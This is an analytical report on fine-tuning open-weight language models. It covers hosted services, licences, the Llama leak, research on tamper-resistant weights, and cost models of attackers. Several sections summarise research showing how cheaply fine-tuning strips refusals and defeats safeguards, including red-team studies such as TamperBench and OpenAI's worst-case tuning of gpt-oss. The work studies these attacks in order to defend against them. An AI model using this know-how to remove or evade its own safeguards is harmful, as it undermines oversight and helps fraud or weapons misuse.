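For reinforcement learning, the program first calls `sample` to get several summaries of the same report. The hospital's own code scores them, sends the summaries and scores through `forward_backward`, and then calls `optim_step`.

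OpenAI's customers could change a few settings and choose among the training methods OpenAI offered. Tinker's customers can define a new way to measure error, change the data during training, or stop when test results get worse. They can also export the LoRA adapter, or a full model with the adapter's changes merged in, and run either one elsewhere.

In June 2026, Thinking Machines retired the Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models from its service, according to Huynh. Unlike customers who lose a tuned GPT-4.1, those who had tuned one of these models could still download the same base model and continue on other machines, though they would have to rewrite their training code.

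Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025 and added its first trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at the same time (Thinking Machines Lab, *Tinker*). It now has competition from Together AI, which extended its standard fine-tuning service to models of that size in March (Together AI, 2026) and has introduced another service in which customers write the training loop and Together runs the chips (Together AI, *Together Post-Training*).

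### What the host can see

Every example that the hospital sends to Tinker passes through Thinking Machines' computers, which also store the checkpoints. The company can therefore scan the data, keep a log, refuse a job or close an account. It promises never to train on customers' content, but it can keep that promise and still check for abuse. A host therefore has some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights. The host and the developer are sometimes the same company. Thinking Machines published the weights of its own model, Inkling, and also offers it on Tinker.

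A host of this kind has less control than OpenAI does. With reinforcement learning, the customer's scoring program stays on the customer's machine, so the host sees the attempts and their scores but not the scoring rule. The host would have to infer from examples whether the customer was rewarding clearer medical advice or more persuasive fraud. It can test a tuned model before export, but it cannot monitor what people ask the model afterward.

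Customers can also leave a hosted service and train a model on their own hardware. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, explains that training on one's own cluster takes more set-up but gives full control of the data, and is required for sensitive datasets. This privacy protects patients' records, but it also hides a fraudster's training data. A company that rents out only the chips can still refuse customers or cut them off, but it doesn't need to see their data to provide the service.

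Avoiding the hosts is easy with a small model, since a job of 50 million tokens takes less than $5 of rented chip time. It is harder with a trillion-weight model, which fills 25 A100s, or seven after quantization, and needs someone who can make the chips work together. Hosts' refusals therefore do little to stop someone whose task needs only 8 billion weights, but they are a bigger obstacle to tuning the largest open models.

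### Request forms, licences and regional limits

A developer can also try to keep some control by gating the download. On Hugging Face, the developer can give users the files as soon as they accept the terms and share their contact details, or review each request first.

A licence can limit what people do with a model after they download it. Thomson Reuters published a smaller version of Thomson for academic and non-commercial use. A law professor can download and test it, but a law firm that used it for paying clients would break the terms. Licences can also exclude regions. Meta's licence for Llama 4 grants no rights to people living in the European Union or companies based there, though they may use products that others build with the model.

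These measures leave the weights unchanged, whereas tamper resistance aims to make the weights harder to fine-tune. Some gates can also be bypassed lawfully. Meta's later Llama licences let recipients pass the weights on if they include the licence, so recipients can post copies that others can download without filling in a request form.

### The Llama leak

Meta announced the first Llama models on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for access, which Meta granted case by case, and the licence barred commercial use. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the files on BitTorrent. Because BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, Meta could not remove the files by closing one site. It asked websites to take down copies and links, but the models had already spread.

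Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. Stanford researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model to make Alpaca for less than $600, and anyone with the leaked files could do similar work without Meta's approval. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta in a letter how it had assessed the risks before the release. In July, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

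Gating downloadable weights fails as soon as one recipient leaks them. Suppose each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 recipients, 63% with 1,000 and more than 99% with 5,000. Gating can therefore work for a small group of testers, but it is a poor way to keep a model secret when thousands of researchers have it.

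Restricting access to a model has some uses even if the weights leak. Llama's restrictions delayed public access by about a week, and its licence continued to constrain people with something to lose from breaking it. The Stanford team limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because Meta's licence ruled out commercial use, and a company that sold a product based on leaked weights would have risked a lawsuit. The licence gives little reason for concern to a fraudster who already expects to break the law.

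A developer can also use the list of recipients to warn everyone about a newly discovered flaw, or to cut off a recipient's access to later versions. If the files leak, the list narrows the search for the source, but it cannot identify the leaker when everyone received identical files.

### The three-month gap

If a developer denies access to its gated weights, or never offers a download, users can turn to a rival's open model. By the cheapest-route condition, they then lose only the advantage their preferred model has over the next-best choice. Joel Hron, the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, told Business Insider that the company is not necessarily tied to Qwen. Harvey, which also makes AI tools for lawyers, built a model on Kimi K3 and launched it a day before Thomson Reuters launched its own.

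In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis to calculate how far downloadable models were behind the best closed model available to the public in December 2026. The best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI, gave the gap in cybersecurity as six to seven months.

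The gap costs nothing if an older model already does the job well enough. If open models could write acceptable summaries of X-ray reports six months ago, a hospital loses little by using one now. The gap matters more when a task has only just become possible. If a tool would earn $10,000 a month once a model is good enough to run it, a developer who has to wait three months for an open model loses $30,000. A developer whose clients refuse Chinese models, perhaps because they share Senator Tom Cotton's concern about hidden backdoors, waits six months and loses $60,000.

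The lag between open and closed models is a permanent disadvantage for anyone competing directly with users of the best closed models. A security team with a six-month-old model may miss flaws that attackers with a newer one can find. In six months the team will catch up with today's closed models, but by then the attackers may have something better. When attackers depend on open models, the lag helps defenders by giving them time to fix flaws already found with closed models.

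Fine-tuning can close the gap in one field. Chen and colleagues say that Thomson, starting from a model roughly as good as the best of November 2025, caught up by as much as seven months on a wide range of tasks. It fell further behind in coding, and tuning left an open model far behind on Terminal-Bench 4. A general measure such as Raschka's can therefore overstate the loss to a law firm that tunes an open model and understate the loss to a programmer whose work resembles that benchmark.

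These estimates also assume that other companies will keep publishing strong models. The Next Web reports that Alibaba wants to charge its biggest users, which would raise costs for a company such as Thomson Reuters. If the leading open developers stopped publishing, people could still tune the copies they had, but the three-month gap would grow as long as closed models kept improving.

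## Weights built to resist fine-tuning

Request forms and licences don't change a model's weights, so some researchers have tried to build the restriction into the weights. Ideally, a hospital could download such a model and fine-tune it to summarise X-ray reports as usual, while a fraudster who fine-tuned the same model to write phishing emails would gain little from doing so.

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) proposed that a self-destructing model should make a harmful task so hard to learn that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". They wrote shortly after the Llama leak and assumed that outsiders would eventually get powerful models' weights, whatever the developers intended.

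### What a harmful task should cost

Starting from scratch here means training a network of the same design from random weights. Henderson and colleagues measure the released model's advantage over that network in data and computing.

Someone with only a few examples wants the best model they can get from them. For a dataset of *n* examples, the released model's advantage is

performance(released, *n*) − performance(random, *n*)

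where each performance is the best that the adversary can find within a fixed budget for trying different training settings. If 100 examples bring the released model to 85% accuracy and the random network to 60%, the advantage is 25 points. For a self-destructing model, the average advantage over datasets of different sizes should be zero or less.

With plenty of data, even the random network may learn the task, and the released model mainly saves computing. For a target performance *p*, the saving is

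computing(random, *p*) − computing(released, *p*)

If reaching 90% accuracy takes 10,000 training steps from random weights and 500 from the released ones, the released model saves 9,500 steps. The defence should reduce this saving to zero as well.

In the formula of Qiu and colleagues, the cost of an improvement grows without limit, but the cost of adapting a blocked model has a ceiling, because nobody would pay more for that than for training a new one. For a large language model the ceiling is very high. A random network has to learn English before it can write a phishing email, so a defence that removed all of the saving from starting with trained weights would make fine-tuning about as expensive as pre-training. Removing even a small part of the saving could matter. If a model cost $200 million to train, a defence that removed a thousandth of the saving would add about $200,000 to the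 fraudster's costs.

### Simulating the adversary during training

The obvious defence is to train the model to do badly at the harmful task, but a little fine-tuning usually reverses this. Henderson and colleagues instead train the model to do badly *after* someone has fine-tuned it. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, has one training loop inside another:

- **Inner loop:** copy the current weights, fine-tune the copy on the harmful task for *K* steps, and record its error after each step.
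- **Outer loop:** return to the original weights and adjust them to increase those errors while reducing the error on a task that the model should still do well.

The outer loop therefore tries to minimise

error on the permitted task − average error on the harmful task during the inner loop

The method also strengthens the simulated adversary by adjusting the size of its training steps and the last layer of its model. A model that always answers yes-or-no questions wrongly has a high error but offers no protection, because the adversary can reverse its answers. The method therefore corrects for such reversals before measuring the error.

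The researchers tried this on BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million weights, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted to keep the model good at identifying each person's profession but prevent it from learning to identify gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". Otherwise, a network with random weights could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples, so the pre-trained model had almost no advantage to remove.

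After 50,000 steps of the outer loop, an adversary ran 50 trials with different settings to find the best way to teach the blocked model about gender. The researchers repeated this search six times with different samples of the data. At every dataset size, the blocked model did about as well as the random network. An older method that removes information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning had no apparent effect. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to make the model resist adversaries who trained it for up to 1,000 steps. The blocked model also learned to identify professions from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny, but it had an advantage because it had already trained on that task.

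This is a very small test. A model with 8 billion weights is nearly 2,000 times as large as BERT-tiny. The experiment blocked one task, preserved one other, and measured only the advantage in data. It did not show whether users could still tune the model for tasks the developer had not thought of, and that ability is a large part of the value of open weights. Starting from a random network is also a realistic alternative for sorting biographies into two groups, but not for writing text.

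### Larger models and tougher tests

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to Llama 3 8B. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and then trains it against simulated attacks of 64 steps. When they trained the model to maximise the adversary's error, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of an attack but fell again as the attack continued. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about its next word gave protection throughout the simulated attack.

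They tested knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking. The questions serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and do not ask for it directly. Guessing gives 25%. The researchers then attacked each model in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps:

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | Best alternative, average after attack |
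|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

TAR prevented fine-tuning from recovering most of the knowledge, but it lowered average accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 points, from about 68% to 57%. It was less reliable against parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, which are the cheapest to use.

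The averages make the defence look stronger than it would be in practice, since an adversary can try several attacks and keep the best result. If 24 attacks left the score at 28% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be only 31%, but an adversary who tried all 26 would reach 70%.

TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary Llama model. A model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to answer it, so fine-tuning only has to stop the refusal.

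Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, compared refusal defences under common conditions. They tested 21 open models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective settings for each. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to give useful answers. One model's general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18% in this way.

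Attacks could push every model's score above 0.74, with or without a defence. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with 45% for the original. Answers in the wrong format accounted for eight points of that loss. The researchers also applied seven defences to three base models themselves, and none withstood full-strength attacks.

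Some defences did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster lowered one model's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The owner of a fine-tuning API might be able to impose similar limits on customers by screening their data and capping the length of jobs, so a defence that fails in downloadable weights could still be useful in a closed model.

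Tamper resistance could also help honest users, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. After such training, Llama 3 8B had an average harmfulness score of 0.35. One of the defences reduced this to 0.26, but it made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

These defences have repeatedly performed worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers introducing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Independent testers have generally found that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

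### Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training

If a safeguard added after pre-training is easy to undo, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the main training set. A gentler filter sent some of these documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

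The full filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips and used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filtered models performed much worse than the unfiltered one on biological threats but just as well on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood.

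That attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $100, so O'Brien and colleagues do not expect the cost of computing to stop a determined adversary. They think the training data may be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that a good fine-tuning dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help.

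The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer, a gap that fine-tuning tests do not reveal. Circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this in an unmodified model, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. The gap could be useful in a closed model, because the owner could let trusted biologists connect the model to a restricted library.

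The approach also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science from the training data can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, while filtering out toxic language or examples of compliance with harmful requests does not have a lasting effect. They leave open whether filtering could limit a skill such as hacking, which overlaps with defending computers. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this often increased the filtered models' scores.

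In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged the main result. They argue that what a model knows at release does not determine how fast it can learn. To prove the point, they construct a simple mathematical model that contains no information about a task but learns it in a single training step. They also fine-tuned the *Deep Ignorance* models for 293 steps, with and without a cheap preparation that leaves a model's answers unchanged:

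| Model | Accuracy on training material | Accuracy on new material |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with preparation | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The preparation eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage on the training material and more than half of it on new material. A similar change made the *unfiltered* model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own. The scores on new material, averaged over three runs, still differ by six points, so filtering may have contributed some resistance. But much of the apparent resistance came from a property that an adversary can change at almost no cost, and the original 10,000-step test could not have shown this.

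### Resisting all unauthorised fine-tuning

The defences so far all require the developer to know which task or subject to block. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make a model resist all fine-tuning that its developer has not authorised. Their motives are to prevent harmful uses and also commercial, since people who adapt an open model cheaply capture value that might have gone to its developer.

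Their method, Private Mask Pre-Training, begins with a short warm-up that identifies the 70% of weights with the strongest influence on the error. The developer then pre-trains only those weights and leaves the other 30% at their random starting values. The finished model uses all of its weights. The developer publishes them all but keeps the list of trained weights (the "mask") secret.

The trained weights have adapted to the fixed values around them. Someone who fine-tunes the model without the list changes both the trained and untrained weights, and changing the untrained ones can disrupt what the trained ones have learned. An authorised user gets the list and changes only the trained weights.

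The researchers compared this with ordinary pre-training on a language model with 1.1 billion weights. The table gives accuracy before and after full fine-tuning without the list:

| Task | Ordinary model | Protected model | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 50.7% → 83.1% | 50.8% → 76.0% | 78% |
| Spotting duplicate questions | 36.8% → 86.5% | 38.7% → 78.2% | 80% |
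| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 36.8% → 71.2% | 32.8% → 59.5% | 78% |
| Judging whether a sentence answers a question | 50.6% → 79.4% | 50.7% → 63.8% | 45% |

On two other tasks, fine-tuning made the protected model worse. But "non-fine-tunable" is too strong a term for a model that still gets about four fifths of the usual gain on three of the other four tasks. Longer training and different step sizes did not recover the rest, though the researchers did not test the model against the range of attacks used on TAR and the *TamperBench* models.

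The evidence that the method leaves the released model unharmed is also weak. Each model trained on only about 164 million tokens, compared with 550 billion for *Deep Ignorance*. Before fine-tuning, both versions scored about 50% on two of the yes-or-no tasks in the table, no better than chance. A method could seriously damage a capable model without such a comparison showing it.

Authorised fine-tuning did at least as well as unauthorised fine-tuning on every task, but Wang and colleagues say that the list only partly makes up for the loss. A hospital that obtained permission might therefore still get a worse result than with an ordinary open model.

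### A key that opens further abilities

A developer may be willing to let people fine-tune a model but want to reserve some of its abilities for approved users. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Tiered Language Models, which let a developer publish one set of weights with two or more levels of ability. Anyone can run the model as published. Users with a secret key can rearrange about 5% of the weights, which gives the model more abilities.

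Rearranging an ordinary model would ruin it, so the developer has to prepare for both arrangements from the start:

1. During pre-training, the model learns from public data in both arrangements. Only the keyed arrangement trains the movable weights, so the public arrangement learns to rely mainly on the others.
2. The developer then fine-tunes the movable weights in the keyed arrangement on private data. A penalty discourages any change in how the public arrangement behaves.

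The researchers built models with 180 million and 650 million weights. With the key, the larger model improved at Spanish and learned to follow instructions, raising its win rate on a standard instruction-following test from about 50% to over 85%. Without the key, its Spanish did not improve and its win rate fell to about 15%. The smaller model learned facts from 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. In another experiment, three keys unlocked German, Turkish and Spanish in turn, and each key after the first also unlocked the earlier languages.

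Training the keyed arrangement on every twentieth step adds about 5% to the computation needed for pre-training. The public version also needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model. The key for the larger model is less than 13 kilobytes because it lists only positions, not the weights themselves.

The researchers tested whether an attacker could bypass the key by fine-tuning the public version on half of the biographies. The model memorised that half but revealed nothing about the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Partial keys were almost useless unless they were more than 90% complete.

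This test favours the defence because the biographies are invented and unrelated, so half of them give no clue to the rest. Half a course in chemistry, by contrast, might help someone work out much of the other half. The public version also memorised the attacker's data as quickly as an ordinary model did, so the design hides what the developer has stored but does not stop anyone from teaching the model the same thing from their own data. El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security, and they found that private training leaves traces in the weights that a stronger attack might exploit.

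A small key is as easy to post online as it is to send to an approved laboratory, and the developer could not cancel it afterwards. The secret list in Private Mask Pre-Training has the same weakness. In both designs, approved users can download and run the model without the developer's help, but one leak gives everyone the same access, as happened with Llama.

### Who bears the cost

| Defence | What the developer must choose in advance | Extra work for the developer | Cost to honest users |
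|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Harmful knowledge or behaviour, with examples | Training against simulated attacks | Lower general accuracy for everyone |
| Data filtering | Subjects to remove | Less than 1% of training computing, before pre-training | Less knowledge of those subjects |
| Private Mask Pre-Training | Nothing about the task | A short warm-up; approving users | Worse results from tuning without the list |
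| Tiered Language Models | Abilities to reserve | About 5% more computing; approving users | No reserved abilities without the key |

A selective defence cannot cover a harm that nobody foresaw. If a developer blocks phishing emails, a fraudster might turn to fake invoices. Henderson and colleagues add that developers need data on the harmful task to block it, and that collecting this data creates its own risks. Selective defences also hinder some honest users. A vaccine researcher may need the virology that a filter removes, and would have to give it back to the model through documents or training.

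General defences avoid the problem of prediction by making fine-tuning harder for everyone. Suppose 1,000 honest developers and 10 dishonest ones tune a model, and a general defence adds $500 to the cost of each project. The honest developers pay $500,000 and the dishonest ones $5,000. An approval system could spare the honest group most of that cost, but a hospital would then need permission from the model's developer to tune weights it had already downloaded, much as it would with a fine-tuning API. If the defence has a commercial purpose, the cost to honest users may be intentional, since the model's developer can sell them the list.

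### Measuring whether a defence adds enough cost

Training steps are a convenient measure of resistance but a poor guide to cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. What matters is the amount that the defence adds to the bill:

added cost = cheapest route with the defence − cheapest route without it

The routes being compared must lead to the same harmful ability, and their costs include data and skilled work as well as computing. Suppose a fraudster could adapt an undefended model for $50, and a defence raises this to $20,000 because the fraudster now needs a large dataset. That would be a substantial barrier if no similar model existed, but if a rival's undefended open model could do the same job for $60, the defence would add only $10 to the fraudster's costs. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge this limit for restrictions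 on access, and it applies equally to their own method.

A convincing test would therefore include the defended model, the same model without the defence, and the best open alternative. People who know how the defence works but did not design it would try to restore the harmful ability as cheaply as possible, using different amounts of data and computing. They would report the cheapest success instead of an average, and count it only if the model was still capable enough to be useful. They would also need to test the harmful skill itself, with suitable precautions, because a few points on a multiple-choice quiz may be poor evidence of whether someone could carry out an attack.

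The same testers should then fine-tune both versions for a range of harmless tasks the developer had not prepared for. A defence that added $20,000 to the fraudster's bill and $50 to the hospital's would be much better than one that added $20,000 to both.

Even a good test can miss easier attacks that the testers didn't think of. According to Rosati and colleagues, a guarantee would require a minimum number of training steps that holds for every attack in a stated class, including attacks that first prepare the model. None of the methods here provides such a guarantee for a large language model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers treat worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before they publish weights. When Casper and colleagues reviewed leading open models, they knew of only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test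 before release.

The added cost also has to deter more than the typical fraudster, because once one person has removed a defence, they can post the altered weights for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of open models with their safeguards deliberately disabled. If removing a defence costs $20,000, that may stop each of 1,000 fraudsters from doing it alone, but they can all use the altered model if one other person pays that much and publishes it.

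## What restriction does to harmful fine-tuning

An altered model posted online is only as useful to a fraudster as its abilities allow. Removing a model's refusals lets people use the abilities it already has, but teaching it a harmful skill it lacks is usually harder. A model that writes fluent business emails already has the skill to write a phishing email, so at most a refusal prevents it from doing so. Removing refusals wouldn't enable a model to break into a company's network if it lacked the skill.

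### Ten examples

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises the best-known result on refusals, a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat on ten harmful examples. Both models then answered most harmful requests. The training cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's public API. The models also complied with kinds of request not included in the examples, so the researchers concluded that the training had removed a general safeguard rather than taught the models anything new. Training on files with no openly harmful content had a similar effect, and training on popular harmless datasets weakened the safeguards less.

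The 2023 result no longer applies to OpenAI's models, because the company tests tuned models before customers can use them and is closing its fine-tuning service. The experiment also provides little evidence of how well Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google lets customers tune, would resist harmful fine-tuning.

Much less has changed for open models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200. In 2025 OpenAI reduced the refusal rate of its open model, gpt-oss, to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. The *TamperBench* attacks of 2026 overcame the refusals of every model tested.

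Some recent open models barely need this treatment. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused such tasks, but this hardly slowed the testers down, as the British institute reports in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

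### Skills that the model lacks

Adding a skill requires examples of that skill, which someone has to find or write. Chan and colleagues think that training code is a minor obstacle, because tutorials and free tools are plentiful, but that the supply of data varies greatly by field. Much laboratory knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by working alongside others and seldom write it down. Chan and colleagues consider removing safeguards extremely cheap but are unsure how easily a small group could add a dangerous capability.

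Specialised biology models provide a more recent test. They learn mainly from biological data, are much smaller than leading language models, and usually come with open weights. Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) found that this works on models of proteins and does little damage elsewhere, but that fine-tuning may undo it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes experiments in which fine-tuning partly restored a missing capability. This work used to require time and experience in computational biology, but GovAI argues that AI coding assistants are reducing the need for both. Adding a harmful skill to one model can therefore become easier because a different model has improved, even if nobody changes the terms of access to the first.

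### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, which few outsiders could match. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

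They then compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what someone might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

| Test | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Tuned gpt-oss compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
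| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Solving problems in unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both solved none | Not compared |

In biology, much of the improvement came from removing refusals. The released model scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused to answer them, while the tuned one scored above the human experts' 20%. Web browsing also helped. In cybersecurity, the released model had never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 practice challenges raised its score on the professional ones by less than the margin of error. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning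 a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but making them on a live system would risk discovery.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

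The study overstates what an ordinary fraudster could do without a million dollars and OpenAI's training software, but it may understate the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible, and Wallace and colleagues list small datasets and simple tools among the reasons their attack might have fallen short.

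The comparison is also already out of date. In April 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's fixed-question tests. By July, Kimi K3 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts without any fine-tuning, though the network had no active defenders. Anyone who repeated OpenAI's experiment on Kimi K3 would start with a much more capable model, so the reassuring result for gpt-oss doesn't apply to Kimi K3.

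### How a lower price changes the number of attackers

Even if fine-tuning adds only a little to what attackers can do, it may change how many of them try. Chan and colleagues argue that each would-be attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against its cost. Attackers differ in their motives and resources, so at any given cost some are almost willing to attack, and cheaper fine-tuning leads some of these to go ahead. The paper's main example is a small non-state group that wants to carry out a chemical attack, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with fraud.

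Suppose 1,000 would-be fraudsters expect gains spread evenly between $0 and $50,000, and the whole operation would cost each of them $20,000. The 600 who expect to gain more than $20,000 go ahead. If cheaper fine-tuning cuts the total cost to $15,000, the number rises to 700.

Cheaper training is unlikely to save an attacker $5,000. A fraudster who needs only a small open model may pay less than $100 for training. If that falls to $10, about two more of the 1,000 go ahead. The price of computing matters much more if the attacker needs a very large model or many rounds of experiments. An attacker who lacks data or expertise would save the most by using a published dataset or a model someone else has already altered.

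Defenders can also use cheaper fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues focus on states, which deter attackers by tracing and punishing them. If better investigations added $5,000 to each fraudster's expected penalties, their number would return to 600. Chan and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning will help this much, because investigators often lack evidence from the right place, which a better model can't supply, and states often can't punish someone in another country. They therefore expect more attacks overall, but accept that better defences, such as automated searches for software flaws, might reduce the damage from each.

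This conclusion relies on the assumption that the benefit of an attack does not depend on how accessible fine-tuning is. That is reasonable for a group with an ideological motive but less so for fraud, because a bank that trains a better phishing filter reduces what fraudsters can expect to earn. If such filters halved every fraudster's expected gain, the gains would run from $0 to $25,000, and only 400 people would go ahead at a cost of $15,000, compared with 600 before fine-tuning became cheaper. The same fall in price can therefore increase or reduce fraud, depending on how much it helps the banks.

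### What one more model adds

The usual reply to warnings about a new open model is that criminals already have search engines and older open models. Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds beyond what people could do without it:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk with everything else already available

In the fraud example, suppose tuning a new model would save each fraudster $5,000, but tuning an existing open model already saves $4,800. Releasing the new model would then save each fraudster only $200 more and bring in four more fraudsters instead of 100, so withholding it would keep out only those four.

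Benchmarks often can't provide the numbers for this comparison. Zhang, Knight and colleagues point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that a model's high score doesn't show whether a novice does better with the model than with the internet alone. They tested this by giving some novices language models and others only the internet. Measuring what fine-tuning adds would require a third group with a fine-tuned model.

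People can also disagree about the baseline. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. UK AISI and CAISI's results for Kimi K3 show how much depends on it:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (best open model in June 2026) | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
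| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |

Kimi K3 was a clear advance over GLM-5.2 for anyone who wanted to attack a network, but it added nothing to what the closed models could do when the institutes tested them with their safeguards switched off. The public versions of those models have safeguards on, so an attacker who can't get past the safeguards gains a good deal from Kimi K3.

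Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. If 25 developers release models one after another, and each model saves fraudsters $200 more than the last, every developer can truthfully report a tiny marginal risk. Together, the models save each fraudster $5,000 and bring in all 100 fraudsters. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers also assess absolute risk. Their comparison probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, because they tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models.

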